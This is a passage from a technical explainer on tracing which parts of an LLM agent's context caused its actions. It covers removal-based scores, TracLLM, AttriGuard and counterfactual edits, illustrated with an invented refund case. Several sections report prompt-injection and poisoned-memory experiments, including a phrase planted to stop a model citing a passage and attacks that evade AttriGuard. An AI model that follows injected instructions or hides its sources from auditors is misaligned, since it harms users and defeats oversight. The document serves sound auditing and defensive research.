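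Thirty-two removals are not always enough. *SelfCite* (Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues, 2025) used ContextCite to choose citations for answers about long documents. Increasing the number of removals from 32 to 256 raised ContextCite's average citation score from 64.3 to 68.9 out of 100. That score measures whether the cited sentences support the answer, so it is only indirect evidence about which sentences influenced it. An auditor can check the fit more directly by leaving a few removals out of it and testing whether the weights predict their effects.

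The same set of removals can be used to score the context for every statement in a response, which saves computation when the answer is long. This helps less with an agent, because its context changes at every step. Removal can also damage the remaining text. If a sentence about Charlie is removed, the "he" in the next sentence may now refer to John. Deleting a tool's output leaves a tool call with no result, which is one reason to replace content instead of deleting it.

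### Faster leave-one-out scores

AttriBoT keeps the leave-one-out score and makes it cheaper to estimate. It combines three savings.

AttriBoT first avoids repeated work. If an auditor removes the 30th sentence, the model's internal calculations for the first 29 do not change, so AttriBoT stores and reuses them. In theory this halves the computation, but Liu and colleagues measured a speedup of about 1.6 times.

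It then removes whole paragraphs, and afterwards removes single sentences only from the paragraphs that mattered most. This works if the effect of removing a paragraph is close to the sum of the effects of removing each of its sentences. On a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, the correlation between the two was 0.97. An agent's context divides naturally into tool outputs, memories and messages, and then into sentences, so it can be scored in the same way.

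The third way to speed up scoring is to have a smaller model from the same family score the larger model's response. Scores from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model had a correlation of 0.94 with those from the 70-billion-parameter version, and scores from a 1-billion-parameter model had a correlation of 0.88. Combining these methods made scoring more than 300 times faster in some settings.

These correlations come from question answering, where both models can usually find the sentence that contains the answer. An agent's choice between a refund and a delivery estimate takes more judgement. A small model might ignore the note about praise that sways the large one, so the auditor should rescore the leading candidates with the original model, as one version of AttriBoT does. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) argues that such fast approximations have no guarantee of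 accuracy and can fail when parts of the context interact. It proposes an algorithm for computing leave-one-out scores with such a guarantee and tests it on a 1-billion-parameter model.

### TracLLM: searching in groups

An auditor often needs only the few passages most responsible for an action, not a score for every sentence. *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) searches for a chosen number of passages, $K$. With 200 passages and $K = 5$, the search can start with ten groups of 20. It scores each group, keeps the five highest-scoring groups, splits each of those in half, and repeats until five single passages remain.

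TracLLM scores a group by testing it alone, by removing it from the rest of the context, and by adding it to different combinations of the other groups, then keeps the highest of the three scores. The third score estimates a Shapley value, except that TracLLM averages only the largest 20% of the group's contributions. An average over all combinations would dilute the contribution of a passage that helps only when another is present. For example, a passage saying that Bob is taller than Charlie helps to show that Alice is taller than Charlie only if another passage says that Alice is taller than Bob.

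In the main tests, Wang and colleagues planted five malicious texts and asked each method to name five passages. The first results column below is for instructions hidden in long documents from the MuSiQue question set, and the second is for false information among 50 retrieved texts.

| Method | Correct share, hidden instructions | Correct share, false information | Seconds per output, hidden instructions |
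|---|---|---|---|
| Each passage alone | 0.94 | 0.87 | 4 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.17 | 0.24 | 192 |
| ContextCite, 500 removals | 0.72 | 0.83 | 411 |
| TracLLM | 0.94 | 0.89 | 404 |

Leave-one-out does badly here because removing one copy of the attack leaves four that still work. Testing each passage alone is about a hundred times faster than TracLLM and nearly as accurate, but it is that accurate only because each planted text was enough to make the attack work by itself. When the attack needed two texts, one containing Bob's favourite phrase and the other an instruction to output it, testing passages alone found 14% of the planted texts, while TracLLM found 95%.

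One experiment used an agent that works with health records and had 50 remembered experiences in its context, three of them malicious. The attacks succeeded between 74% and 93% of the time, depending on how the attacker had built them. Removing the five memories that TracLLM ranked highest cut the success rate to at most 7%. At least two of those five were not malicious, because the method returns $K$ items (here, five) even if fewer mattered. A memory in the top five is therefore worth a closer look, but its rank doesn't prove that it was malicious.

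Asking a model which passages led to its answer would take even less compute. For false information from one question set, 88% of GPT-4o's citations were correct, but this fell to 50% when the planted texts included the words "Do not cite this passage".

### Scores learned from attention

A model's attention weights record how strongly it draws on each earlier token as it writes the next one. Collecting them takes almost no extra compute, since the model calculates them anyway. But a large model has many attention heads, each with its own weights and often its own role. Simply averaging the weights across heads gave good attributions for some models and poor ones for others.

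Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, use removals to learn which heads to rely on. Their method, AT2, scores a component as

$$\text{score}(c_i) = \sum_{\ell, h} \theta_{\ell h}\, A_{\ell h}(c_i)$$

where $A_{\ell h}(c_i)$ is the attention that head $h$ in layer $\ell$ pays to the component while the model writes the response, and $\theta_{\ell h}$ is the learned weight of that head. In an example about an American football match, one head attended closely to the three field-goal distances that the model's sentence listed, while two others attended to apparently unrelated words.

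Training used 2,000 examples with 32 removals each, or about 64,000 passes through the model. After training, scoring a new response took less than half as long as one pass, and the scores were about as good as those from running new removals for each response. To remove text during training, Cohen-Wang and colleagues blocked the model's attention to it rather than deleting it, which kept the remaining words in their original positions.

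AT2 suits a company that runs its own model and wants to score thousands of actions. It also worked for tracing a reasoning model's answers back to its written thoughts. However, the tests covered answers and summaries, and the attention heads that help explain which number a model copied may be little help in explaining why an agent chose one tool over another. Retraining AT2 on removals from the agent's own logs would be sensible.

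### Revealing a run in order

The methods so far treat the context as a collection of parts. Qian and colleagues use the fact that an agent's context builds up over time. They take the final action $a$ and compute its log-probability after each component of the run, $C_1, C_2, \dots$, in the order in which the components appeared. A component's score, which they call its temporal gain, is the increase when it arrives:

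$$g_i = \log \pi(a \mid C_1, \dots, C_i) - \log \pi(a \mid C_1, \dots, C_{i-1})$$

Applied to the refund, with more invented numbers, this gives:

| Revealed so far | Probability of the logged call | Gain | Leave-one-out score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | 0.0001 | | |
| + Ticket | 0.02 | 5.30 | 3.00 |
| + Order lookup | 0.19 | 2.25 | 0.03 |
| + Policy document | 0.17 | −0.11 | −0.06 |
| + Memory | 0.60 | 1.26 | 1.26 |

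Unlike leave-one-out scores, the gains add up to the whole change in log-probability from the instructions alone to the full context. The last component's gain equals its leave-one-out score, because the context just before it is revealed is the same as the full context with it removed.

The gain can mislead because it reflects when the agent acts as well as why. The lookup has a higher gain than the memory, although removing the lookup from the full context changes almost nothing. An agent like this one would normally look up the order right after reading the ticket, so it is unlikely to issue a refund at that point, whatever it eventually decides. Once the lookup is done, a refund becomes a plausible next step, and this raises the lookup's gain.

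The order in which inputs arrive also affects their scores. If the harness had loaded the memory before the ticket, the exact call would still have been nearly impossible without an order number, so the memory's gain would have been almost zero and the ticket would have received most of the credit. If two memories contain the same information, the first tends to receive the credit and the second looks unimportant. An auditor can check for this by computing the gains in a second order, provided the rearranged context still makes sense.

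### Drop and hold

After finding the components with the highest gains, Qian and colleagues score the sentences inside them. They borrow a pair of measures that Chuang and colleagues had developed for improving citations. For a sentence $s$ in component $C_i$, with $C_{\le i}$ standing for the run up to and including that component,

$$\text{Drop}(s) = \log \pi(a \mid C_{\le i}) - \log \pi(a \mid C_{\le i} \setminus s)$$

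$$\text{Hold}(s) = \log \pi(a \mid s) - \log \pi(a \mid C_{\le i})$$

The drop is meant to capture necessity and the hold sufficiency, and the final score is their sum. As *SelfCite* shows for its own version, the term for the full context cancels:

$$\text{Drop}(s) + \text{Hold}(s) = \log \pi(a \mid s) - \log \pi(a \mid C_{\le i} \setminus s)$$

So the score compares the action's probability given only the sentence with its probability given everything except the sentence.

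An agent rarely sees a sentence by itself, and without instructions, a request or a list of tools, the model is very unlikely to write a refund call. The first term therefore depends on tiny probabilities. Suppose the memory contains two sentences. Sentence A records an earlier refund of 40 euros on another order, and sentence B reports that customers praise quick refunds. Deleting A lowers the call's probability from 0.60 to 0.55, while deleting B lowers it to 0.20. When the model sees only A, the call's probability is one in ten million, compared with one in a billion for B, because A at least resembles a refund record. The total scores are about −15.5 for A and −19.1 for B, so A ranks first even though B matters far more to the decision.

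Chuang and colleagues reduce this problem by keeping the user's question and the earlier part of the response when they test a citation alone. Qian and colleagues' formula, as written, conditions only on the sentence. For an agent, it would be better to keep the instructions, the request and the tool list in both terms.

### An adviser swayed by one success

In one of Qian and colleagues' cases, an agent acts as a family's financial adviser and is instructed to be extremely frugal. It advises a user to look at cheaper alternatives to an expensive gaming laptop. The user buys the laptop anyway and later reports that it has saved money and brought in extra income. When the user then asks about a $1,000 ergonomic chair, the agent recommends buying it.

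The user's report about the laptop had the highest gain of any component. In its highest-scoring sentence, the user said that the laptop's performance had helped them earn 800 dollars, and in the second-highest, that buying good tools can save money. Qian and colleagues conclude that the agent applied a single success too broadly. This is plausible, since the agent also retrieved the laptop story before answering.

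The scores are weaker evidence than they look, however. The report came in an earlier round than the question about the chair, so the formula calculates its gain from two probabilities of a chair recommendation before anyone had mentioned a chair, and both must have been tiny. If the final recommendation refers back to the laptop, the report could also have gained by making those words more predictable. A more direct test would keep the question about the chair, remove the laptop story from the conversation and from memory, and check whether the agent still recommends the purchase.

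In another case, a restatement scored higher than the original information. A fitness coach that normally favours heavy lifting recommended gentle exercises to a user with an injured knee. The highest score went to the coach's earlier reply, in which it had switched to a safer plan, rather than to the user's message reporting the injury. The reply may well have influenced the final advice more directly, but an auditor looking for the origin of that advice has to trace the reply back to the user's message.

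### What the evaluation measured

Qian and colleagues built eight runs with Llama-3.1-70B, seven designed by hand and one taken from a public benchmark. Five annotators marked the sentences they thought most likely to have contributed to the final action, and a sentence counted as correct only if all five marked it. Hit@k is the share of tests in which at least one correct sentence appears among a method's top $k$.

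| Method | Hit@1 | Hit@3 | Hit@5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop and hold | 0.9375 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.8125 | 0.9375 | 1.0000 |
| ContextCite | 0.8125 | 0.9375 | 0.9375 |

All of these figures are multiples of one-sixteenth, which suggests that the evaluation covered 16 components. If so, drop and hold led with 15 correct answers to 13, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

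The labels are also a limited test. The annotators could read the run but could not see the model's internal workings, so agreement with them shows only that people find an attribution plausible. A method could score well by choosing sentences that resemble the action, because people tend to choose those too. It would lose points for correctly identifying an influence that nobody expected, which is the kind auditors most need to find. The annotators marked sentences only within components that the first stage had selected, so the figures don't measure whether the gains identified the right components.

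### What a probability can miss

A passage that the model used can still get a low removal score if the model also knew the fact from training. *Cited but Unused* (2026) tested whether removal scores can separate claims a model drew from its context from claims it drew from its own knowledge. On AUROC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, leave-one-out scored between 0.541 and 0.667 across six models, and ContextCite scored 0.507 on the one model it was tested on. The paper attributes these results to removal measuring whether the model needed the passage, rather than whether it used it. Removal scores therefore suit a developer deciding whether to delete a memory, but not an auditor who wants to know where a customer's address came from.

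*How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) describes a way to adapt leave-one-out scores to the second question. The method sets negative scores to zero, converts the rest to shares of the total, and treats a segment as supported by the context if its share is at least $1/k$, where $k$ is the number of segments. But if any score is positive, however small, at least one segment will count as supported, because shares that add up to one cannot all be below $1/k$.

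Scores for a fixed action also depend on its exact wording. Suppose the order record gives the price as "84.00", the ticket gives it as "84 euros", and the logged call refunds "84.00". Without the lookup, the agent issues almost as many refunds but usually writes "84". The probability of the logged call might then fall from 0.60 to 0.12. This gives the lookup a score of 1.61, above the memory's 1.26, even though the lookup mainly affected how the agent wrote the amount and had almost no effect on whether the agent paid it.

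The auditor can fix this by scoring only the part of the call that states the decision. *ContextCite* can score any stretch of a response, given the text before it. If the call begins with the tool's name, such as "refund", the auditor can score that name and leave out the amount. This works less well for an email or a recommendation, where the decision may be spread over several sentences that the agent could have written in many ways.

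All of these methods need access to the model's probabilities, and AT2 also needs its attention weights. Many companies build agents on hosted models that return only text. *TracLLM* can work with such models by generating a new output from each reduced context and measuring how many word sequences that output shares with the original. This measure is risky for tool calls, because a refund to the wrong customer could share nearly all its words with a refund to the right one.

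The auditor can instead go back to sampling and count how often the agent takes the action. Thirty draws with the memory and thirty without it would usually be enough to reveal a fall from 70% to 20%. For the lookup, where the rates are 70% and 68%, the auditor would need about 4,300 draws in each condition just to reduce the standard error of the difference to one percentage point.

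## Editing tool outputs and comparing what the agent does

Editing a tool output can show that an agent uses it, even when the agent would have acted much the same without it. In the refund case, deleting the order lookup hardly changed the refund rate. But suppose the auditor keeps the lookup, edits its result to show that the parcel arrived an hour ago, and finds that refunds fall from 70 to 12 in 100. That drop would show that the agent uses the record. Deleting it made little difference because the ticket already described a late parcel, so the agent assumed much the same thing without it.

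### Choosing an edit

| Edit | Example in the refund case | What the comparison shows |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the component | Remove the result of the order lookup | Whether the agent needed it, given everything else in the context |
| Replace it with something neutral | Put an ordinary, uneventful order record in its place | Whether the particular details mattered |
| Change one value | Make the parcel eleven days late instead of six | Whether the action depends on that value |
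| Keep the text, change its source role | Move the note about praise from memory to a user message | Whether the action depends on where the text seems to come from |
| Repair the history | Correct a date that the agent misread two steps earlier | Whether the earlier mistake led to the action |
| Insert inert text of equal length | Replace the note about praise with an equally long note about opening hours | Whether the content mattered, or only the presence of another note |

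*Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) argues that blaming an agent's behaviour on its history should involve changing that history and letting the agent continue. A person who only reads the finished transcript can't tell a cause of failure from something that happened alongside it.

Researchers can test an agent with four classes of change to its context. In a healed history, the researcher corrects earlier errors or substitutes an ideal history. In a provenance swap, the researcher attributes identical text to a different source. A placebo, or length-matched synthetic history, has as many tokens and turns as the original but inert or idealised content. In a counterfactual injection, the researcher adds an error, an outdated value or a summary where there was none. Plain deletion, which is not one of the four, shortens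 the context as well as removing content, and a placebo avoids this. For all four classes, the agent must continue from the same state of its environment, which can be difficult to restore.

### The same words under another role

A chat model receives its context as a series of messages, each labelled with a role such as system, user, assistant or tool. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested how much these labels matter. The researchers planted a wrong claim in a model's own reasoning, such as "5 × 16 = 96", and asked the model to audit its reasoning. In other versions, they also showed the model the same claim in a user message, as the output of a calculator, or in a block marked as memory within a system message. A judge model recorded whether the tested model explicitly identified the claim as wrong.

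Researchers tested 12 combinations of model and task, with 30 problems in each. In ten of them, models explicitly corrected errors significantly more often when the wrong claim was moved from their own reasoning to at least one outside role, such as a user message or memory block. The most effective role raised the correction rate by between 23 and 93 percentage points. Llama-3.3-70B never flagged wrong arithmetic in its own reasoning, but it flagged 87% of the same claims when they appeared in the memory block and only 3% when they were presented as a calculator's output. On logic puzzles, a user message worked best, with 93% of errors flagged. In the two combinations without a significant rise, the models already flagged 67% and 77% of the errors in their own reasoning.

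These comparisons change two things, because the model sees the claim twice when it appears under an outside role. Chen and colleagues checked for this with Qwen2.5-72B. Repeating the claim inside the model's own reasoning raised the correction rate by only 6.7 points, which could be chance. They also tried a series of wrappers:

| How the second copy appeared | Errors explicitly corrected |
|---|---|
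| No second copy | 16.7% |
| In square brackets | 33.3% |
| After the word "NOTE" | 36.7% |
| In a tag with no meaning and no role | 40.0% |
| In a memory block in a system message | 70.0% |

Just setting the claim apart accounts for 23 of the 53 points, and the system role and memory label account for the other 30. A nonsense label in a system message did worse than the memory label, so the word "memory" matters too.

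The result also depends on what the auditor counts as a change in behaviour. The models often worked out the right answer without mentioning the planted error, so relabelling the claim had little effect on their final answers. An auditor who compared only the final answers would have concluded that the role hardly mattered.

If an agent resists false memories in a test, that result is established only for the instructions used in the test, because other instructions can reverse it. On problems that Qwen2.5-72B had solved correctly, it adopted a wrong claim 83% of the time when the claim was planted in its own reasoning, but at most 3.3% of the time when the claim was planted in an outside source such as a memory block. When Chen and colleagues added a sentence telling the model to treat the memory as true and not verify it, the rate for the memory block rose to 70%.

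Checking the exact text that reaches the model is also worthwhile. The template for Gemma-3, one of the models tested, has no tool role, so the calculator version was identical to the version with no second copy. If nobody had noticed, this would have looked like evidence that tool outputs don't affect Gemma-3.

### A synthetic past

*The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) used synthetic history to separate the effect of a long record's content from the effect of its length. Two copies of a model played up to 500 rounds of a trust game, in which both do well if they cooperate, but each has an incentive to defect. Llama-3.3-70B cooperated about half the time when it could see the last two rounds, but only 6.9% of the time when it could see the last 80. The drop could be because the model handles long contexts badly, or because the longer record contained more defections.

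To find out, they kept 80 rounds in view but replaced all except the latest two with records of mutual cooperation.

| Model | Cooperation with 80 real rounds | Cooperation with 78 synthetic and 2 real rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 6.9% | 97.4% |
| Llama-4-Scout-17B | 2.2% | 87.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 9.5% | 84.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3.4% | 36.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 34.8% | 45.4% |

Length stayed the same, so it can't explain these differences. But the synthetic rounds both removed evidence of defection and added evidence that the other player was reliable, and either change could have restored cooperation. A second experiment, using another game, partly addresses this ambiguity. GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 3.1% of the time when given a synthetic history that mixed cooperative and uncooperative rounds in roughly their original proportions, compared with 41.8% when given a purely cooperative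 history. Three of the other four models cooperated at least 94% of the time with either history.

The jump from 6.9% to 97.4% also overstates how much the edit would change a single decision. Liu and colleagues applied it in every round, and the two real rounds came from the models' own play, so one cooperative move could encourage the next. An auditor studying one refund should make the edit at that step and count only the next action.

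### What spoils an edit

An edit is hard to interpret if it changes several things at once. In an experiment that Pakhomov and Nijkamp designed but have not run, one version replaces an agent's own errors with another agent's errors and attributes them to the other agent. They warn that comparing this version with the original history cannot show the effect of the source, because the errors also differ, so they add two versions that differ only in the attribution. They also give the long histories the same number of tokens and turns.

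An edit can also contradict the rest of the context. If the auditor changes the delay in the order record from six days to eleven, the ticket still lists six. The agent might ask the customer about the discrepancy, and the auditor would then be measuring its response to the conflict instead of to the longer delay. The auditor can avoid this by changing both. Keeping the context consistent is harder when the agent has already acted on the world. If the agent issued a mistaken refund earlier and the auditor removes that step from the history, the shop's accounts still show the payment, so the next lookup would return a refund that nobody in the history had made. Pakhomov and Nijkamp call this combination off-support, meaning it lies outside the situations the comparison is supposed to cover.

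A replacement may also look artificial to the model or convey something unintended. NeuroTaint's placeholder, "No relevant information found.", is harmless as a web search result, but as an order lookup result it suggests that the order does not exist, which might stop a refund by itself. A real record for a similar order would be safer. The auditor can also try several replacements meant to be neutral. If the agent issues a refund 65% of the time with one and 30% with another, at least one of them isn't neutral.

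### How many runs are enough

Suppose the auditor runs the agent $n$ times with the original context and $n$ times with the edited one. If the action occurs at rates $p_1$ and $p_0$, the 95% margin of error on the difference is approximately

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_0(1-p_0)}{n}}$$

With 30 runs of each version and both rates near one half, the margin of error on the difference is 25 percentage points, so an observed difference of 20 points would be compatible with no effect. Reducing the margin to 10 points takes about 190 runs of each version, and reducing it to 5 points takes about 770.

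The praise memory's effect of 50 points is well outside the 22-point margin for 30 runs at its rates, but detecting a smaller effect takes more runs. If rewording the ticket lowers refunds from 70% to 55%, the auditor needs about 160 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. Researchers can easily overestimate their ability to detect small effects. Pakhomov and Nijkamp planned to use 288 starting states, with three runs of each per version, and said in an early draft that they could detect effects of 4 to 5 points. They later corrected this to about 8 to 10 points.

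Repeated runs from one context and single runs from many contexts measure different things. Thirty runs from the refund context describe this agent's decision about this customer. Chen and colleagues ran each of 30 problems once per version, with random sampling turned off, so their results describe how the model behaves across such problems. Because they used the same problems in every version, they could compare each problem with itself, which usually gives a more precise result. In one of their combinations, the correction rate rose from 66.7% to 83.3%, with a p-value of 0.06 from their paired test. Treating the two sets of answers as unrelated would give about 0.13.

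An auditor who tests many components should also expect some false alarms. If 20 components have no influence, testing each at the usual 5% level will flag one of them on average. After Chen and colleagues corrected for the number of comparisons, nine of their ten significant combinations remained significant.

### AttriGuard: testing a call before it runs

AttriGuard, a defence by He and colleagues, runs this kind of experiment while the agent is working. It is meant to stop prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in content that a tool returns, such as an email or a web page. Before each tool call, AttriGuard checks whether the agent would still make the call if the tool outputs contained the same facts but sounded less like commands.

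1. The agent reads the original context and proposes a call.
2. A second model rewrites the newest tool outputs. AttriGuard stores the rewritten versions, so it processes each output only once.
3. AttriGuard assembles a second context from the user's request, the agent's past actions exactly as they happened, and the rewritten tool outputs.
4. The same agent reads this second context and proposes its next calls.
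5. AttriGuard looks for an equivalent of the original call among them. The tool must be the same. If the arguments match too, apart from formatting, the call passes. If they differ, a judge model reads the user's request and both versions and decides whether the original call still serves the request.
6. A call that passes runs as normal. Otherwise, AttriGuard blocks it and returns an empty result with a warning to stay on the user's task.

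He and colleagues designed three kinds of rewriting. The first turns code-like structures into sentences, so a record with an amount of 100 and a recipient X becomes "The amount is 100 and the recipient is X." The second changes direct address into reported speech, so an order to send a document becomes a statement that, according to the text, someone should send it. The third weakens claims of necessity, so a payment "required to complete this task" becomes one that the text claims is "relevant to the task". Their main experiments used only the first two.

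The procedure approximates a quantity that He and colleagues call the control effect of the tool outputs on a call $c$:

$$CE_t(c) = \log p_t(c) - \log p_t^{(0)}(c)$$

Here $p_t(c)$ is the probability that the agent proposes the call in the original context, and $p_t^{(0)}(c)$ is the probability after an edit that keeps the evidence and details in the tool outputs but removes their influence as instructions. The control effect has the same form as a leave-one-out score, but uses this edit instead of deleting the outputs. If a hidden instruction raises the probability of a bank transfer from 0.01 to 0.60, the control effect is 4.1.

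AttriGuard rewrites all the tool outputs in the same way, whatever call the agent proposed. Removing only the phrases that led to the call would be ideal, but the auditor would need to know already what caused it. AttriGuard can't access the probabilities of most commercial models, so it only checks whether the call reappears in one new response.

Fixing the past actions keeps small differences in planning from accumulating until the two runs are no longer comparable. But those actions include any reasoning the agent wrote. If an injected email has already led the agent to write "I must now transfer the money", that sentence stays in the second context and might cause the agent to make the transfer again. The test therefore measures something closer to the direct effect of the tool outputs than to their total effect.

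### What AttriGuard achieved

No attack succeeded against AttriGuard on AgentDojo in tests with four models and four types of prepared attack. Without a defence, more than 75% of attacks on GPT-4.1 mini and Qwen3-32B succeeded in some settings. With AttriGuard, the agents completed about 3% fewer ordinary tasks on average, used roughly twice as many tokens and took about three times as long. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, agents completed 67% of ordinary tasks with AttriGuard and 38% with CaMeL.

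In ablations on GPT-4.1 mini, 12% of attacks succeeded when AttriGuard only turned code-like structures into sentences. None succeeded when it also changed direct address to reported speech. Letting the agent act on the rewritten outputs also stopped every attack, but the agent then completed only 62% of ordinary tasks, compared with 71% under the full method, probably because rewriting loses details that the tools need.

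Performance fell more on long tasks. Llama-3.3-70B completed about 20% fewer travel tasks, some of which need 18 tool calls. Every legitimate call has to reappear to pass the test, but the agent's choices vary between runs. If each legitimate call had just a 2% chance of failing, about 30% of runs with 18 calls would lose at least one. He and colleagues suggest asking the user to confirm a flagged call instead of blocking it.

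He and colleagues exclude cases in which the user fully delegates the decision to the content. If a user asks an agent to complete the to-do list in a file, an attacker who can edit the file only needs to add an item. The agent would be doing what the user asked, so the attribution would be correct, but the user would still be harmed. They include partial delegation, as when a user tells the agent to write to Alice or Bob depending on a web page's language. That user has not authorised the page to add Carol as a recipient. After also removing attacks that involve no tool call, they kept 92 of 96 user tasks and 882 of 944 attack cases. Attackers who know how the defence works can sometimes get past it, mainly when their goal could pass for a reasonable step in the user's task.

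A blocked call suggests that something in the tool outputs was directing the agent, but it doesn't show which output. The auditor could find out by rewriting one output at a time. AttriGuard would probably also miss the cause of the refund, even if a tool had returned the note about praise. "Customers praised the agent for earlier refunds" is already a plain report, so rewriting it would change almost nothing. The agent would make the refund call again, and AttriGuard would allow it.

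### Solutions that agents see and ignore

An auditor who finds decisive information in an agent's context may assume that the agent used it. Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* by placing complete solutions in agents' working environments. In Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) and SWE-Bench (software repairs), the solution was a file called "solution.sh". In AppWorld, where agents manage everyday apps, the help text listed a command that "returns the complete solution to this task". The researchers tested GPT-OSS-120B, GLM-4.7 and versions of Command A Reasoning.

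| Benchmark | Runs in which the agent saw that the solution existed | Runs in which it opened, ran or requested the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 79–81% | 37–50% |
| SWE-Bench | 53–98% | 6–17% |
| AppWorld | Over 90% | At most 6.3% |

Both columns show percentages of all runs. On AppWorld, GPT-OSS-120B saw the command's description in 97.5% of runs and called the command in 0.5%. Adding the solutions raised its success rate by 11.4 percentage points on Terminal-Bench, 2.6 on AppWorld and 1.0 on SWE-Bench.

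Whether an agent used the solution depended on other parts of its set-up. On Terminal-Bench, after finding the file, GPT-OSS-120B used it 18% of the time at its low reasoning setting and 46% at its high setting. On SWE-Bench, adding a dedicated tool for editing files made agents less likely to use a solution they had found, although they solved more tasks overall. Engländer and colleagues suggest that an agent with such a tool starts editing instead of looking around. So the tool list can change how much a document influences the agent, even if the document stays the same.

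They attribute the results to a lack of curiosity. Another possible reason is that a file labelled as the answer looks like something the agent shouldn't use. Any conspicuous edit carries this risk. They did try other names and formats, and the agent used the file more often when instructed to investigate every file it discovered. Under either explanation, an auditor who finds a document in the log, even a decisive one, has only weak evidence that the agent relied on it.

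### When a tool is worse than no tool

In *Don't Blindly Trust It*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) studied the opposite problem, agents that rely on tool outputs they should have rejected. They gave an agent three versions of a task with the same instructions, tools and number of steps, changing only whether its searches returned faithful evidence, no evidence, or paragraphs from the wrong pages. The scores for HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts, measure how closely the words of the answer match the correct one, out of 100. The scores for FEVER, a fact-checking set, are the percentage of correct verdicts.

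| Task and model | Faithful evidence | No evidence | Wrong evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-7B | 44.8 | 22.3 | 4.7 |
| HotpotQA, GPT-4o | 65.8 | 52.7 | 2.8 |
| FEVER, Qwen2.5-7B | 84.2 | 67.1 | 11.0 |

Wrong evidence lowers Qwen2.5-7B's score on HotpotQA by 40 points, and the middle column lets an auditor split this loss in two. The model loses 22.5 points because it no longer has good evidence, and another 17.6 because the bad evidence leads it away from answers it could have given unaided. GPT-4o can answer more of the questions unaided, so most of its loss is of the second kind. The score does not show whether an agent used the wrong evidence or gave up on finding an answer, since both would score close to zero.

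Even when the searches returned related but unhelpful passages from the same question's material, Qwen2.5-7B scored 9.5, well below its score with no evidence. The pattern also held for arithmetic problems, where the same model solved 83% with a reliable calculator, 52% with no feedback from the calculator, and 14% with a misleading one.

When only an early search was misleading and later ones returned good evidence, the score regained much of what it had lost, reaching 39.1. An auditor who corrupts one early result and checks only the final answer could therefore underestimate that result's influence, so the auditor should also check the next search query or tool call.

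### Between seeing a value and answering with it

Agents can also lose accuracy after a tool has returned the right value. *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (Zhang, Chundur and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 158 multiple-choice questions and PHREEQC, a program that simulates water chemistry. The agent either received the program's report in its context or received a table of contents and had to open the report to read it. With the table of contents, accuracy fell by 11.3 points for GPT-5.1 and by 7.9 for GPT-5.2, although the second drop could be due to chance.

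PHREEQC always gives the same output for the same input, so the researchers could rerun all 11,007 simulations and find where each answer went wrong. They divided the process into three stages. Build is the share of runs in which the agent computed the correct value. Exposure is the share of those runs in which it then saw the value. Closure is the share of runs in which it gave the correct answer after seeing the value.

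| GPT-5.2, questions with numerical answers | Build | Exposure | Closure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report in the context | 65.0% | 96.6% | 95.3% |
| Table of contents | 62.5% | 90.7% | 82.4% |

Multiplying across each row shows that the agent computed, saw and gave the correct value in about 60% of runs with the report and 47% with the table of contents. The largest drop came between seeing the value and giving it.

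In one case, GPT-5.1 had to find an acidity level. The report contained the correct answer, 2.751, but the agent had also told the program to write selected results to a separate file, where the same value appeared as 2.75065. The agent opened only that file, cut off the last digits and chose 2.750. With the table of contents, GPT-5.2 did not open the report in 60% of runs. In the 35 runs where it saw a number that rounded to the correct option but truncated to a wrong one, it chose the wrong one 26 times.

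The two versions in this comparison differed in their instructions as well as in how they delivered the report, a flaw of the kind described above. The simulation tool's description discouraged further reading when the report was already in the context and required it when the agent had only the table of contents. To address this, Zhang and colleagues stopped GPT-5.2 after its first successful simulation and continued from that point both with the report in the context and with only the table of contents, using the same system prompt. Providing only the table of contents still reduced accuracy by 9.4 points (95% interval 4.6 to 14.5).

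They then used two more edits to find out why. Closure stayed at about 82% when they told GPT-5.2 to round correctly and not truncate. It rose to 99% when they told the model to take the value from the report, while the share of runs that computed the right value hardly changed. The agent's choice of file was therefore the main problem, and the rounding errors followed from it.

GPT-5.4 had the same habit. With the table of contents, it left the report unopened in 42% of runs and its closure fell from 99% to 89%. Its overall accuracy stayed about the same because it also computed the correct value more often. When it was told which file to use, its accuracy rose by about eight points.

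## Testing the influence of retrieved documents and stored memories

In the refund case, a retriever, not the agent, selected the note about praise. Retrievers typically rank stored records by their similarity to the customer's request and add the top few to the context. This makes documents and memories harder to test than tool outputs. A record can affect an action only if the retriever returns it, and if someone deletes it, another record may take its place in the context. The agent may also have written the record months before the action.

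### Three places to remove a record

| Where the auditor removes the record | What the agent sees instead | What the comparison measures |
|---|---|---|
| The store | Whatever the retriever now returns, at this step and later ones | The effect of deleting the record for good |
| The retrieved set, with the gap refilled | The next record in the ranking | The effect of this record compared with its replacement |
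| The visible context | Nothing | The effect of this text on this action |

Suppose the shop's harness retrieves one memory per ticket, and the memory store contains a second, similar note about praise. If the auditor deletes the first note from the saved context, refunds fall from 70 to 20 in 100. If the auditor deletes it from the memory store and runs the retriever again, the second note takes its place and refunds fall only to 66. The first result shows that the note influenced this refund, and the second shows that deleting it from the memory store would hardly change how the agent treats the next customer.

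Behnam and Wang (2026), in *Causal Memory Policy*, split the value of keeping a memory $m$ in the store, for a given request $q$, into two factors:

$$U(m \mid q) = P(m \in R \mid q) \cdot U_R(m \mid q)$$

Here $R$ is the retrieved set, $P(m \in R \mid q)$ is the chance that the retriever returns the memory, and $U_R$ is the change in the expected outcome when the set contains this memory instead of the next one in the ranking. The same formula applies to refund rates: if the retriever returns the note for 5% of late-parcel tickets, and the note raises the refund rate on that 5% by 50 percentage points compared with its replacement, then deleting the note lowers the rate across all late-parcel tickets by 2.5 percentage points.

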